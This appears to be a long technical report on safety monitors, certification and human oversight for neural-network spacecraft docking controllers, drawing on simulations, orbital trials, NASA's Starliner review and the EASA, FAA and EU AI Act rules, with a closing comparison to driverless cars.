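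A speed limit is useful only if the thrusters are strong enough to enforce it. Dunlap and colleagues derived the thrust needed in the worst case, when orbital motion works against the braking, but their printed condition leaves out the spacecraft's mass and so compares a force with an acceleration. Their spacecraft has a mass of 12 kilograms and 1 newton of thrust along each axis, so it can brake at 0.083 metres per second squared. Holding the limit takes about 0.004 metres per second squared at 100 metres, well within that capacity, but 0.29 at the stated maximum range of 10 kilometres, which exceeds it. A separate cap on speed reduces the problem at longer range. The error doesn't matter at docking distances, but it is a good reason to have someone else check a monitor's proof before relying on it.

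### Networks that come to need their monitor

If a network trains with a monitor correcting its mistakes, it may never learn to avoid them. Hamilton and colleagues tested this by training 880 networks to balance a pendulum, dock in two dimensions or dock in three. They varied the type of monitor, the training algorithm and how the reward treated interventions, and repeated each combination with ten random starting points. After training, each network attempted its task 100 times, with and without the monitor.

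In the docking tasks, the spacecraft started at rest 100 to 150 metres from the target. It succeeded if it came within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and it crashed if it arrived faster. The table gives average success rates for networks trained by proximal policy optimization, the algorithm Oestreich and colleagues used, and paired with an implicit monitor that switched to a backup.

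| Task | Penalty for each intervention in training | Success with monitor | Success without monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking in 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Some networks had clearly become dependent on the monitor. In the first row of the results table, their average score fell from 2.0 to −22.4 when the monitor was off. The table has no separate rate for limit violations, but the score included a deduction for every step spent speeding, and no other penalty was large enough to explain the fall. Whether a network became dependent varied with the random starting point, and dependence was less likely when the network lost points for each intervention.

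The third row is also puzzling, because those networks averaged −33 with the monitor running, which again seems possible only if they were often speeding. The monitor apparently did not enforce the speed limit. Hamilton and colleagues found that implicit monitors were generally less consistent than explicit ones, and they got the best results from training with an explicit monitor that switched to a backup.

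Networks trained without a monitor but penalized for breaking the limits were consistently among the best. This is a practical way to train for docking because crashes in a simulator are harmless. Engineers could add the monitor before flight and test the network both with and without it. If the network docks safely only with the monitor, the two count as one protection against a collision, though the hazard analysis may have counted them as two.

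These experiments ended where the most dangerous part of a real docking begins, since reaching a point 20 metres away counted as success. More recent simulations go further:

- Arora, Lima and Olivares-Mendez (2026), in *Massively GPU Accelerated Reinforcement Learning with Constraints for Autonomous Spacecraft Docking*, trained a network to obey 17 limits and flew it with no monitor. It captured the target in 79 percent of attempts. A conventional controller captured it every time but broke limits about three times as often.
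- *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) put a forbidden sphere with a radius of 5 metres between the spacecraft and its docking point, and used a barrier function to steer the network's commands around it. The filter offers only "a soft assurance", because a bad enough network can still miss the dock.
- Meinert, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions for Safe Free-Flying Robotic Spacecraft Operations*, turned European Space Agency safety guidelines into barrier functions for capturing a tumbling satellite. The functions cover the approach corridor, the direction the spacecraft points, its rotation rate and the movement of its robotic arm.

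Arora and colleagues' results suggest that rewards and penalties alone can reduce violations but not eliminate them, so a monitor would still be useful in flight. Meinert and colleagues' work comes closest to what a certifying authority would need, because each barrier function comes from a written rule that the authority could check, but they tested it only in simulation. *Safety-Guaranteed Imitation Learning from Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) reports a demonstration on hardware as well. Its network learned to copy a conventional controller that was too slow to run on board, and the same barrier functions shaped the training examples, the training itself and the final commands. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a full-scale test of the method on VISTA, a modified F-16 research jet.

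### Learned controllers in orbit

In the earliest of the recent trials, in February 2025, researchers used a network to speed up route planning for the station's Astrobee robot. The network had very little authority. It only suggested an initial route to a conventional planning program, which then improved the route until it met the usual conditions. According to *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station* (2025), the program needed 60 percent fewer steps for routes with rotation, and 50 percent fewer for routes around obstacles like those in the training data. A poor suggestion should mainly slow planning, because the program still has to find an acceptable route.

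In the US Naval Research Laboratory's trial that May, the network directly controlled the forces and rotation of Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 centimetres wide that moves by blowing air with electric fans. The robot completed eight manoeuvres in about seven minutes, including half-metre moves and 20-degree turns. Chapin and colleagues set a limit on its position error and kept Astrobee's standard controller as a backup.

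During the first attempt to return to the dock, the error exceeded the limit, and the software switched to the standard controller, which held the robot still. An operator on the ground then started another attempt with the network, which docked the robot while the communication link was down. The network was less accurate than the standard controller throughout the tests, but it stayed within the limits for success on the manoeuvres it completed. The switch to the standard controller is the best evidence from space that a backup can take over from a learned controller during a docking, but it is a single case with a slow robot indoors.

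The University of Würzburg in Germany tested a learned controller on InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite that turns by speeding up or slowing down three internal wheels. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) report in *LeLaR* that the controller, a neural network, first pointed the satellite on 30 October 2025, settling within one degree of the target on each axis after 114 seconds. The network commanded only the wheels, so it could change the satellite's attitude but not its orbit.

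The team surrounded the network with a "Safety Cage". Software first limited the wheels to 1,000 revolutions per minute on two axes and 500 on the third, and later to 1,500 and 700. An independent monitor ran alongside the controller and would shut it down if the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees per second on any axis. The satellite would then drift without commands until an operator reset it. Each experiment could last at most 15 minutes.

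In two sets of tests in December 2025, the network brought the satellite within one degree of its target in all 13 manoeuvres, while the standard controller did so in 5 of 13. The comparison favours the network, because engineers had designed the standard controller for a mission that needed an accuracy of only 17 degrees and had not tuned it after launch. The team also measured the errors with the satellite's own gyroscopes, so the figures show how accurately the satellite turned from its starting position, not how accurately it pointed at a star or a place on Earth.

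The hardware behaved differently from the simulation. The wheels sometimes took up to 20 seconds to start responding, and their speed readings jumped by as much as 185 revolutions per minute. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026), a review, notes that comparing the commands, wheel speeds and attitude made it possible to tell real delays from false readings. The network coped with both problems without retraining, which is encouraging, but the Safety Cage never had to intervene, so it remains unproven in an emergency. The fallback also suits this satellite unusually well, because InnoCube has solar panels on every long side and can tumble without running out of power. Doing nothing would be unsafe for a capsule five metres from a docking port.

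In October 2026, *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* reported a more recent flight in which a network had control at a higher level. The network chose where a small satellite should point its sensor, and conventional software turned the satellite. The sensor had to stay within 30 degrees of its target and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. About 1,250 seconds into one test, the two requirements conflicted, and the network correctly chose to point the sensor away from the target to avoid the Sun.

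The engineers also built a "watchdog", which uses activity inside the network to predict how well it is about to perform. When they applied it to the flight data, the predicted performance began to fall about 350 seconds before the satellite missed its pointing requirement. During a docking, a warning that early could let a crew pause the approach before anything went wrong. But the watchdog is a statistical model fitted to simulated flights, so it may fail in the same unfamiliar conditions as the network. It can add to a monitor with fixed limits but shouldn't replace one. The team also flew a monitor of this kind but has left its performance for a later paper.

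*Learning in Orbit* (2026) describes another 2025 experiment, in which a spacecraft trained a network on board to interpret thermal images and used the results to control its attitude. The network supplied the measurements rather than the commands, so a monitor that checked only the commands would not catch a misread image. Any docking controller that depends on a camera has the same problem.

### How a monitor can fail

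#### Bad measurements

A monitor that shares the network's sensors can be wrong at the same time as the network. The docking speed check is much more sensitive to speed errors than to distance errors. With v₁ = 2n, a distance reading 10 metres too long raises the limit by only 2 centimetres per second, but a speed reading 10 centimetres per second too low lets the spacecraft exceed the limit by 10 centimetres per second undetected. DART's receiver had a velocity error of about 60 centimetres per second, so a monitor using its data could have let the spacecraft approach at several times the limit.

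Engineers can allow for errors by tightening the limit. If the distance may be wrong by 1 metre and the speed by 2 centimetres per second, lowering the limit by 2.2 centimetres per second is enough. This works only while the errors stay within the expected range, so the monitor should also have a sensor that the network doesn't use, such as a simple laser rangefinder. Chapin and colleagues suspect that a faulty position estimate caused Astrobee's failed docking. The resulting error was large enough for the monitor to detect, but a slow drift in the estimate might have carried the robot off course without crossing the threshold.

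#### A late takeover

A monitor has to hand control to the backup early enough for the backup to succeed. Suppose a capsule is closing at 0.2 metres per second and can brake at 0.02 metres per second squared. It needs 1 metre to stop, so a monitor that assumes an instant response might wait until the capsule is 1 metre from the port. If the changeover takes three seconds and a faulty network accelerates the capsule towards the port at 0.02 metres per second squared during that time, the capsule will hit the port at 0.23 metres per second, faster than it was moving when the monitor reacted. To stop in time, the monitor would have to act at 2.4 metres.

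Engineers can measure such delays on the ground and include them in the calculation, but hardware can change in orbit. InnoCube's wheels responded much more slowly than in its simulation, and five of Starliner's thrusters stopped working during its approach. A capsule that loses half its braking thrust needs twice the distance to stop, so the monitor's calculation needs to use the thrust that is actually available. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model no longer holds when the real system differs significantly from the model.

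#### The wrong limit

A monitor can also enforce its limits perfectly and still allow an accident. The benchmark speed limit depends on the distance to a single point. The real station is about 109 metres wide, so a capsule could obey that limit while drifting into a solar panel. It could also reach the port at a permitted speed but tilted at the wrong angle. Limits on the corridor, attitude and rotation would cover these cases, but designers can only write such limits for hazards they anticipate.

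The backup manoeuvre may also be wrong. On Starliner, a monitor that always responded to trouble by retreating would have commanded the manoeuvre that investigators later warned about.

#### Needless takeovers

A cautious monitor may interrupt approaches that are going well. Suppose it makes ten checks a second during a five-minute final approach and wrongly rejects one command in 10,000. If the errors are independent, it will interrupt about 26 percent of approaches. Each interruption uses propellant and may require another attempt, and a crew that sees many of them may ignore the monitor or switch it off.

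Engineers could require several bad readings in a row before the backup takes over, but that would delay a necessary takeover. Small corrections are a better way to reduce the disturbance, since an unnecessary one may hardly affect the path, but they require access to the low-level commands. *A Practical Framework* notes that a monitor that can change only the planned waypoints tends to intervene unnecessarily and can't directly enforce limits on speed or torque. A company that sells a sealed docking controller would therefore make it harder for anyone else to add a good monitor.

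### The monitor and the crew

A monitor and a crew both differ enough from a learned controller to catch many of its mistakes, but they tend to miss different ones.

| | Automatic monitor | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | A fraction of a second, plus any delay in the thrusters | Several seconds or more |
| Information | Usually the capsule's sensors and navigation | Displays, a camera picture and sometimes a window |
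| Hazards it can catch | Those that engineers have written as limits | Any that the crew recognise, including unexpected ones |
| Evidence before flight | Proofs and very large numbers of simulated approaches | A limited number of tests with people |
| After years without a failure | Works as before | May pay less attention |

The crew are more useful against bad measurements if they have an independent view of the port. In the common-cause formula, the crew and the monitor can both have a low β for errors in the network's training, but a monitor that uses the network's position estimate has a high β for errors in that estimate.

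A monitor can also protect a spacecraft from unsafe commands from its crew. In the Mir collision, the cargo ship was moving at 3 metres per second, which the benchmark speed limit with v₁ = 2n would have forbidden at any distance under 1.4 kilometres. But the ship's radar was switched off, so a monitor that relied on it would have had no measurements to check against the limit.

Designers have to decide whether the crew or the monitor prevails when they disagree. An F-16 pilot can override Auto GCAS, according to Defence Blog. A docking crew should have a similar power when the spacecraft is far from the station and there is time to question an alarm. Dunlap and colleagues allow this kind of intervention. In their scheme, the monitor normally returns control to the main controller as soon as the danger passes, but a person who sees something odd can "pause" the operation. The backup then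 stays in control until people have investigated.

In the last few metres, the crew could instead have the authority to command the backup to stop the capsule at any moment, but not to make the monitor allow a faster approach.

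## Who certifies, who grants exceptions and what the rules for AI say

Engineers can propose when a crew or a monitor may overrule a docking controller, but NASA decides whether to approve the proposal for flight, mostly using evidence from the company building the spacecraft. NASA could use the same procedure for a neural network, although Boeing's Starliner showed how badly the procedure can go when NASA knows too little about the vehicle. Aviation regulators and the European Union have been writing rules for learned systems. None of those rules governs a NASA docking, but they call for kinds of evidence that NASA has never had to request.

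### From a plan to a certificate

The document that NASA officials signed for Crew Dragon in November 2020 was its Human Rating Certification Plan. The work behind such a signature starts years earlier. NASA's *Crew Transportation Technical Management Processes* (2015) describes the main steps for a commercial vehicle:

1. At a certification baseline review, the company and NASA agree on the design, the schedule and the company's plan for certification.
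2. The company analyses the hazards, tests the system and sends NASA the results.
3. At a design certification review, before the first crewed test flight, they record the exact hardware, software and manufacturing processes, along with the conditions under which the certification holds. The vehicle can then receive an interim certification.
4. A readiness review clears the vehicle for its crewed test flight.

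The interim certification probably explains how two astronauts could fly to the station in Crew Dragon before NASA had certified it.

NASA checks the evidence one requirement at a time. Each requirement has an owner, a named person at NASA who follows it until the evidence is complete. The company submits a verification closure notice with its evidence that the vehicle meets the requirement. Specialists from other NASA offices review the notice, and the owner then recommends to a board whether to accept it and describes any remaining risk. Hazard reports go through a similar process.

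For a learned controller, the record from the third step would have to include the network's weights. The company would also need to keep the simulator, the reward and the training program under the same control as its drawings. Otherwise, nobody could later determine how it produced the network NASA approved.

### Insight and approval

NASA distinguishes between oversight and insight. Its *Crew Transportation System Certification of Flight Readiness Plan* (2022) defines oversight as the items that need NASA's final approval, all of which the contract must name in advance. They include the certification plan, the test plan, the hazard reports and the closure notices. Insight is what NASA learns by following the company's work, for instance by attending its reviews. An engineer with insight may hear that the company is changing its thruster software but have no power to stop it. If the change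 affects a hazard report, though, NASA must approve the revised report.

NASA can't follow everything closely, so it concentrates on the riskiest areas. It asks whether the company's staff are experienced, whether outsiders review their work and whether parts of the company are free to challenge each other. It also asks whether the design is mature, simple and reliable, with comfortable margins. The answers lead to one of three levels of involvement:

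- NASA follows the work and reviews what the company submits.
- NASA also carries out some of the analysis jointly with the company.
- NASA also does its own independent verification, with its own models and more detailed data from the company.

A learned docking controller would belong at the third level because it would be new, it would contribute directly to the risk of a collision, and nobody could say with confidence how much margin it had.

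### Who signs before a flight

Even after certifying a design, NASA must certify flight readiness before every mission. It confirms that the company built that vehicle as approved, that the mission stays within the certified limits and that the staff have the right training. The company is responsible for certifying any change since the last flight, and NASA for approving the evidence.

The Commercial Crew Program, the space station programme, the technical authorities and the directorate that runs flight operations must each sign to endorse the flight. They then make a joint recommendation to the agency's leaders, who sign last. The technical authorities cover engineering, safety and crew health. Their funding and careers don't depend on the programme, so they should find it easier to refuse to sign. Anyone who disagrees can file a formal dissent, which NASA called a "dissenting opinion"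 until 2020.

NASA revised this procedure in March 2021 to include lessons from the early Dragon and Starliner flights, so Crew Dragon's own certification may have differed in detail.

A flight-by-flight review would suit a learned controller well. If the company had retrained the network since the last mission, it would have to show why the new version was acceptable. The review would catch the change only if somebody compared the network's weights with the certified ones. A digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if any weight changes, would make this easy.

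### How a company asks for an exception

NASA calls any formal request for relief from a requirement a variance. Its rules for commercial crew vehicles define three kinds.

| Kind of variance | How long the relief lasts | When the company asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Exception | Permanently | At any time |
| Deviation | Temporarily | During design or planning, for a situation it expects |
| Waiver | Temporarily | After NASA has approved the baseline system, for a situation nobody foresaw |

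People often use "waiver" for all three kinds of relief, so the inspector general's use of the word doesn't establish which kind NASA granted Crew Dragon from the manual control rule. If the inspector general meant it in the strict sense, the relief was temporary, and NASA granted it after approving the baseline design.

A request must contain at least four things. Suppose that a company wants to fly a learned controller without giving the crew hand control in the last five metres:

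- **The reasons.** The crew would have only seconds to act, and a mistaken takeover could itself cause a collision.
- **The risk with and without approval.** The company estimates the chance of a collision in each case.
- **The protections in place.** An independent monitor can stop the capsule.
- **The effectivity, meaning which vehicles and flights the variance covers.** It might cover two named missions with one version of the network. Without that last condition, a retrained network would inherit permission that NASA gave to a different controller.

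The programme's boards review each request for an exception and decide whether to grant it. A request for an exception to SSP 50808, the International Space Station's rules for visiting vehicles, goes through the station programme's own procedure, so changing how a capsule docks might need two decisions.

The second item matters most for a learned controller. Let e be the chance that the network makes a dangerous error in the last five metres, m the chance that the monitor stops it, c the chance that the crew catch an error the monitor has missed, and t the chance that the crew cause a collision by taking over wrongly. Then

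risk without hand control = e(1 − m)

risk with hand control = e(1 − m)(1 − c) + t

Removing hand control lowers the risk if t is greater than e(1 − m)c. If, for illustration, m is 99 percent, c is 20 percent and t is 1 in 100,000, the result depends on the network.

| Dangerous errors by the network | Risk without hand control | Risk with hand control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 approaches | 10 in a million | 18 in a million |
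| 1 in 200 approaches | 50 in a million | 50 in a million |
| 1 in 100 approaches | 100 in a million | 90 in a million |

A company that is too confident in its network will therefore sincerely conclude that the crew's controls are the bigger danger. The reviewers should ask how high the network's error rate would have to be to reverse that conclusion, and whether the tests rule out a rate that high.

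### What the public can see

NASA publishes its requirements, standards and certification procedures. SpaceX's hazard reports, closure notices, software and numerical models mostly stay private, partly to protect trade secrets and partly because export law restricts spacecraft technology. Outsiders can therefore find out which requirements Crew Dragon had to meet, but rarely how SpaceX showed that it met them.

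Exceptions are also hard to see. The manual control waiver became widely known through an audit more than five years after the certification. The public also has an incomplete account of Starliner's 2024 flight, because NASA published its investigation with redactions agreed with Boeing. The Space Review found that most of the redactions covered the technical causes of the thruster failures and helium leaks, with fewer in the chapters on management.

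Publishing a network's weights would help outsiders less than publishing software usually does, because they could not read the control rule from the weights. They would learn more from the list of conditions the network trained on, the number of simulated failures and the text of any variance. A company could probably release those without revealing how to build the controller.

### How oversight of Starliner failed

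Starliner lost thrusters as it approached the station, and investigators of the flight named three root causes, none of them technical. NASA had taken a "hands-off approach" early in the programme. Boeing had done too little systems engineering, so the thrusters operated outside the range for which it had qualified them. The programme also accepted more risk because it wanted two companies to succeed.

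The hands-off approach was partly written into the early agreements. According to the report, as quoted in Zimmerman's *NASA on Starliner*, NASA teams were "prohibited from providing feedback during key design phases" or from insisting that Boeing resolve their comments. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the agency lacked the knowledge it needed to certify the spacecraft with confidence. SpacePolicyOnline quotes him as adding that "insight versus oversight was not applied consistently".

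One result, according to findings reproduced by SpaceQ, was that Starliner's propulsion system lacked the two-failure tolerance NASA required for the burn that brings the capsule back to Earth. The flaw dated from early development, but nobody identified it until shortly before the crewed flight. Counting backups is one of the easier checks in a certification, so an agency that can miss this flaw for years might easily miss a gap in the conditions a neural network has trained on.

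NASA did know about other problems. Tests before Starliner's first flight in 2019 had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than they were qualified for, and thrusters failed on both uncrewed flights. NASA followed its procedure when it accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the overheating, but the description of the risk was wrong. In the investigators' view, NASA misjudged how serious the problem was.

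The way people argued about safety made this harder to correct. Some of the 66 people the investigators interviewed felt that NASA had to show that Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove that it was safe. One described holding an opposing view as "pushing a rock uphill". Reversing the burden of proof in this way would be especially harmful with a learned controller, because a doubter could seldom point to a faulty line of code and would have only a worry about what the network might do in untested conditions.

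After Starliner docked, NASA and Boeing had to decide whether its crew should return in it. The roles of the crew programme, the station programme and Boeing overlapped, so it was unclear who had the authority to decide. Teams outside the crew programme felt excluded, while people within it felt overwhelmed by those teams' advice. NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside group that reports on the agency's safety, thought that promptly declaring a mishap or close call would have made the lines of authority much clearer.

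Schedule pressure lasted for years as the launch date kept slipping. In 41 of the 60 months before the flight, the scheduled launch was no more than six months away. With a launch that close, there is always a reason to postpone a long test until afterward.

#### What NASA and Boeing replied

NASA accepted the findings and promised corrective action. It said no crew would fly on Starliner until engineers had understood and corrected the technical causes and fully qualified the propulsion system. Isaacman put much of the responsibility on NASA, which had accepted the vehicle and launched the crew. When asked whether he was worried about oversight of SpaceX, he said NASA should be equally careful with every contractor, whatever its past success.

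Boeing said it had made "substantial progress" on the technical problems and "driven significant cultural changes" in the 18 months since the flight. It also said NASA's report would reinforce this work.

Zimmerman, a space writer who favours commercial contracts, disputes the diagnosis. SpaceX had the same freedom as Boeing and produced a capsule that works, so in his view the fault lies with Boeing and NASA should stop buying from it. The comparison shows that a project can succeed under light supervision. But NASA couldn't know in 2014 which company would do better, and it expected more from Boeing, which went on to fail. Closer insight would have helped NASA find out sooner that Boeing was doing worse.

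Strict approval can also delay a project and lead its developers to abandon a design. In a comment under Zimmerman's post, a reader recounts a 2019 interview in which SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, listed the sources of Crew Dragon's delays. One was a switch from landing on rocket thrust to landing under parachutes, because certifying the first method would have taken too much time and money. A developer of learned controllers might face the same choice and use the network only for tasks where a mistake is harmless, which could be a reasonable outcome for a first certification.

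### The inspector general's audit of June 2026

On 30 June 2026, NASA's inspector general released IG-26-011, an audit of the whole Commercial Crew Program. It found that NASA had been overconfident in Boeing because of the company's long spaceflight experience and its use of parts that had flown before. NASA supervises a contractor less closely when, among other things, it has experienced staff and proven designs. These are sensible criteria, but they should count for less when a company combines familiar parts in a new way. The same caution would apply to using a network design in a capsule because it works well in drones.

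The auditors also criticised NASA for taking 21 months to classify the 2024 flight as a serious mishap, and blamed ambiguous rules for the delay. They warned that staff shortages could weaken NASA's oversight further. Howell (2026), in *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope*, lists the six recommendations:

- Withhold further payments to Boeing until NASA has certified Starliner.
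- Agree on a schedule with Boeing for the next flights.
- Record and resolve every problem from the crewed flight in NASA's mishap system.
- Give NASA access to the companies' flight-simulation tests of hardware and software changes.
- Clarify the rules for classifying mishaps.
- Give priority to hiring people with critical skills.

The fourth recommendation, which responds to NASA's failure to use its rights to Boeing's simulator data, is the most relevant to a learned controller. A company may retrain a network more often than it changes ordinary flight software. If NASA saw only the final scores, it would not know how many versions the company had tried or what had gone wrong with the rejected ones. If a company trains 20 networks, each with a 10 percent chance of passing a test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 88 percent. A single pass therefore means little unless NASA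 knows about the other 19 networks.

NASA agreed with all six recommendations but may not carry them out soon. NASA OIG's *Semiannual Report* (2026) reports 101 recommendations from its audits that NASA had yet to carry out at the end of September.

### Europe's plan for certifying learned systems in aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, has the most detailed method for approving a trained network. It published guidance in 2024 and opened its first formal rule proposal for comment in November 2025. A planned second proposal would apply the general method to particular parts of aviation.

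EASA calls its method learning assurance. Aircraft developers usually draw their work as a V, going down from requirements to code and up again through tests. EASA adds a second V in the middle for the data and the training, which turns the figure into a W. An applicant has to:

1. Define the operating domain, the range of conditions in which the system will work.
2. Show that the data cover the whole domain, in realistic proportions, and keep the test data separate from the training data.
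3. Record how the network was trained and show that it performs well on data it has not seen.
4. Show that the network still behaves correctly after engineers have converted it to run on the aircraft's computer.
5. Test the complete system against its requirements.

The second step is new compared with NASA's practice. It matters because test data can include every condition but in the wrong proportions. Suppose that engineers test a network that finds the docking port in camera images. It fails on 50 of 10,000 images, an error rate of 0.5 percent, and those 50 include all 12 images that show a low sun behind the port. If 8 percent of real approaches have a low sun, and the network fails on those too, its error rate in service will be about 8 percent.

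EASA also expects the system to monitor whether it is still inside its operating domain, record data for later investigation and give people explanations suited to their task. EASA sorts systems into three levels by how much they do, and the level affects what people must be able to do. Level 1 systems assist a person, level 2 systems work in a team with one, and level 3 systems act largely by themselves. A docking network whose crew watched throughout and could override any command would probably be level 2. If the crew stepped in only when an alarm sounded, it would probably be level 3, which the guidance and the first proposal do not yet cover.

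They also leave out reinforcement learning, the method used to train Oestreich and colleagues' docking network. EASA's data requirements suit a fixed set of examples, but a network trained this way generates its own examples by flying in a simulator, and they change as it improves. Late in training, a good network rarely enters bad states, so it may encounter few of those in which a crew would most need it to respond well. Developers could log every state the network visited and compare the log with the operating domain, but a regulator would still have to decide how much coverage was enough.

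Developers might also avoid the gap by training a second network to copy a conventional controller, as one of the spacecraft studies with barrier functions did. Learning from correct examples is supervised learning, which EASA covers, but the developers would have to show separately that the examples were worth copying.

EASA's guidance does not allow a network to keep learning in service. The applicant freezes it before approval, and a retrained network needs a new assessment.

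### The industry standard and the American roadmap

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have been preparing a joint process standard for machine learning in aircraft, which SAE numbers ARP6983 and EUROCAE numbers ED-324. It was still a draft at the end of 2025. Such a standard isn't law, but regulators can accept it as one way to meet their requirements, as they did with the existing standard for aircraft software.

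The draft covers networks that developers train by supervised learning and then freeze. It derives requirements for the model and its data from the safety requirements of the whole aircraft, so a reviewer can trace a requirement to the data, though not to individual weights. For example, a requirement to find the docking port in low sunlight would lead to a requirement for enough images taken in low sunlight. The draft leaves human authority and most backup arrangements to the standards for the whole aircraft.

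The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes how the agency intends to proceed but sets no requirements for applicants. The FAA wants to start with low-risk uses, gain experience and rely on industry standards where it can. It also wants people to treat AI as a tool, so that responsibility stays with those who design and operate it.

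The FAA's AI roadmap distinguishes learned AI, which is fixed when it enters service, from learning AI, which continues to change. The FAA thinks it can adapt its existing methods to learned AI, but learning AI would need some form of continuing assurance that nobody has yet worked out. Until there is a general method, applicants have to agree with the FAA on what evidence is sufficient for each project.

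### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components of certain products. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee such a system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a safe stop. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer.

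That last point goes beyond NASA's manual control rules, which deal mainly with what the crew can command. But Article 14 is much weaker in another respect. A capsule that gave its crew only a reliable "hold" command and a "retreat" command might well satisfy it, because the crew could reject the controller's plan and stop the capsule safely. The same capsule would fail NASA's rule 4.5.1, which requires that the crew be able to fly any path the vehicle can reach. The safe state also has to be chosen carefully, because switching off a docking controller five metres from the port may cause a collision, even though switching off a network that sorts job applications does no harm.

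Other articles require that training data be relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible, and that the provider keep logs and monitor the system after selling it. The Act allows a system to keep learning in service. Changes from that learning don't trigger a new assessment if the provider described them in advance and the original assessment covered them.

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing those dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were late. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to aircraft, but EASA has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules.

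The table compares the four as they stood at the end of 2025. The drafts and dates have kept changing, so anyone planning a certification should check the latest texts.

| | EASA | SAE and EUROCAE draft | FAA roadmap | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Guidance, with rules proposed | Draft standard | Statement of plans | Law, with a delay proposed |
| Training data | Must cover the domain in realistic proportions | Must meet requirements traced from the aircraft's | No specific requirement | Must be relevant and representative |
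| Operating domain | Applicant defines it | Applicant defines it | No specific requirement | Provider states the intended purpose and limits |
| Monitoring | Checks during use, and recorded data | Mostly left to the design of the whole aircraft | Important for systems that keep learning | Logs, and monitoring after sale |
| Human authority | Depends on the level of automation | Left to other standards | People remain responsible | People can override and stop the system |
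| Learning in service | Not allowed | Not covered | Needs a new method | Allowed within limits assessed in advance |
| Still undefined | Reinforcement learning and level 3 | Reinforcement learning | What evidence is enough | Detailed technical standards |

### Where the new rules meet NASA's method

NASA already does much of this. It certifies a spacecraft only for stated conditions, which serve the same purpose as an operating domain. It starts from hazards, assigns an owner to each requirement, records the exact design it has approved and reviews the design again when it changes. EASA's frozen network fits that system easily, but a network that kept learning between flights would not, because the flight readiness review depends on the company building and flying the same design that NASA certified.

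NASA has never needed evidence about training data, because Crew Dragon's control laws weren't trained on examples. Its closest requirement is that engineers check their simulators against real measurements. A flaw in a simulator can hide mistakes in any controller tested there, and it can also cause mistakes in a network trained there, so NASA would have to examine the simulator as part of both the design and the tests. It would also need proof that the company had withheld some test conditions from the people training the network, and that the network on the flight computer gave the same outputs as the one the company had tested.

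NASA's rules are stricter in other areas. None of the four texts has requirements as definite as NASA's that the system tolerate two failures without a collision and that test pilots rate the manual controls. A company could meet every data requirement in EASA's guidance and still have a single camera whose failure would blind both the network and its monitor. Other safety rules would catch that in an aircraft, but a company that applied only the AI guidance to a spacecraft would have to take those protections from NASA's rules.

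## The same conditions tested on driverless cars and software agents

NASA wrote its protections for spacecraft, but trained networks already drive taxis and carry out long tasks on computers. Five questions from the docking case can show how far the same approach would work for them:

1. Is the operating domain narrow and stated?
2. Is there a safe state to fall back to?
3. Is there time for a person to act?
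4. Is the override independent of the thing it overrides?
5. Can an outside authority refuse approval?

A software agent here means a language model that chooses and carries out a series of actions on a computer, such as running programs, changing files or sending email.

| | Docking | Driverless cars | Software agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, stated domain | Yes | Stated, but full of unpredictable people | Usually not |
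| Safe state | Yes at a distance, but not near the port without working thrusters | Usually, by stopping out of traffic | Only where someone can undo the actions |
| Time to act | Minutes far out, seconds near the port | Rarely before a crash, often after a stop | Rarely for one action, often for a whole task |
| Independent override | Partly | Partly | Only if the agent cannot reach the controls |
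| Outside refusal | Yes, by NASA | Yes in California, but not from the federal government | Not for general models in the United States |

### Driverless cars

Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, carries passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. It limits its cars to mapped areas and to conditions it has approved, so they have a stated operating domain. But city streets are less predictable than the space station's surroundings, because pedestrians step out without warning and drivers run red lights.

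The readiness of a driverless car is usually argued through a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò et al., 2023) describes Waymo's. Its top claim is that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. Claims about the hardware, the driving and the running of the service support it, each with its own evidence. For example, a claim that the car yields to pedestrians at night might rest on simulations, closed-track tests and records from the road.

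In a safety case, unlike in NASA's requirement-by-requirement checks, the company also chooses the claims. This suits a new technology because no regulator has to know the right design in advance, but a reviewer then has to look for claims the company left out.

#### Stopping safely

A driverless car that can't continue has to reach a minimal risk condition, usually by pulling over or stopping in its lane. This is easier for a car than for a capsule because a parked car needs no thrust to stay where it is, but the car still has to choose the right place to stop.

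In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the crash for a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over was the car's fallback, and it was dangerous because the software chose it based on that mistake.

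Staying put would have been much safer there, but it can be the wrong choice. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Some Waymo cars stopped and stayed at dark junctions, blocking other traffic, and could have delayed an ambulance. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

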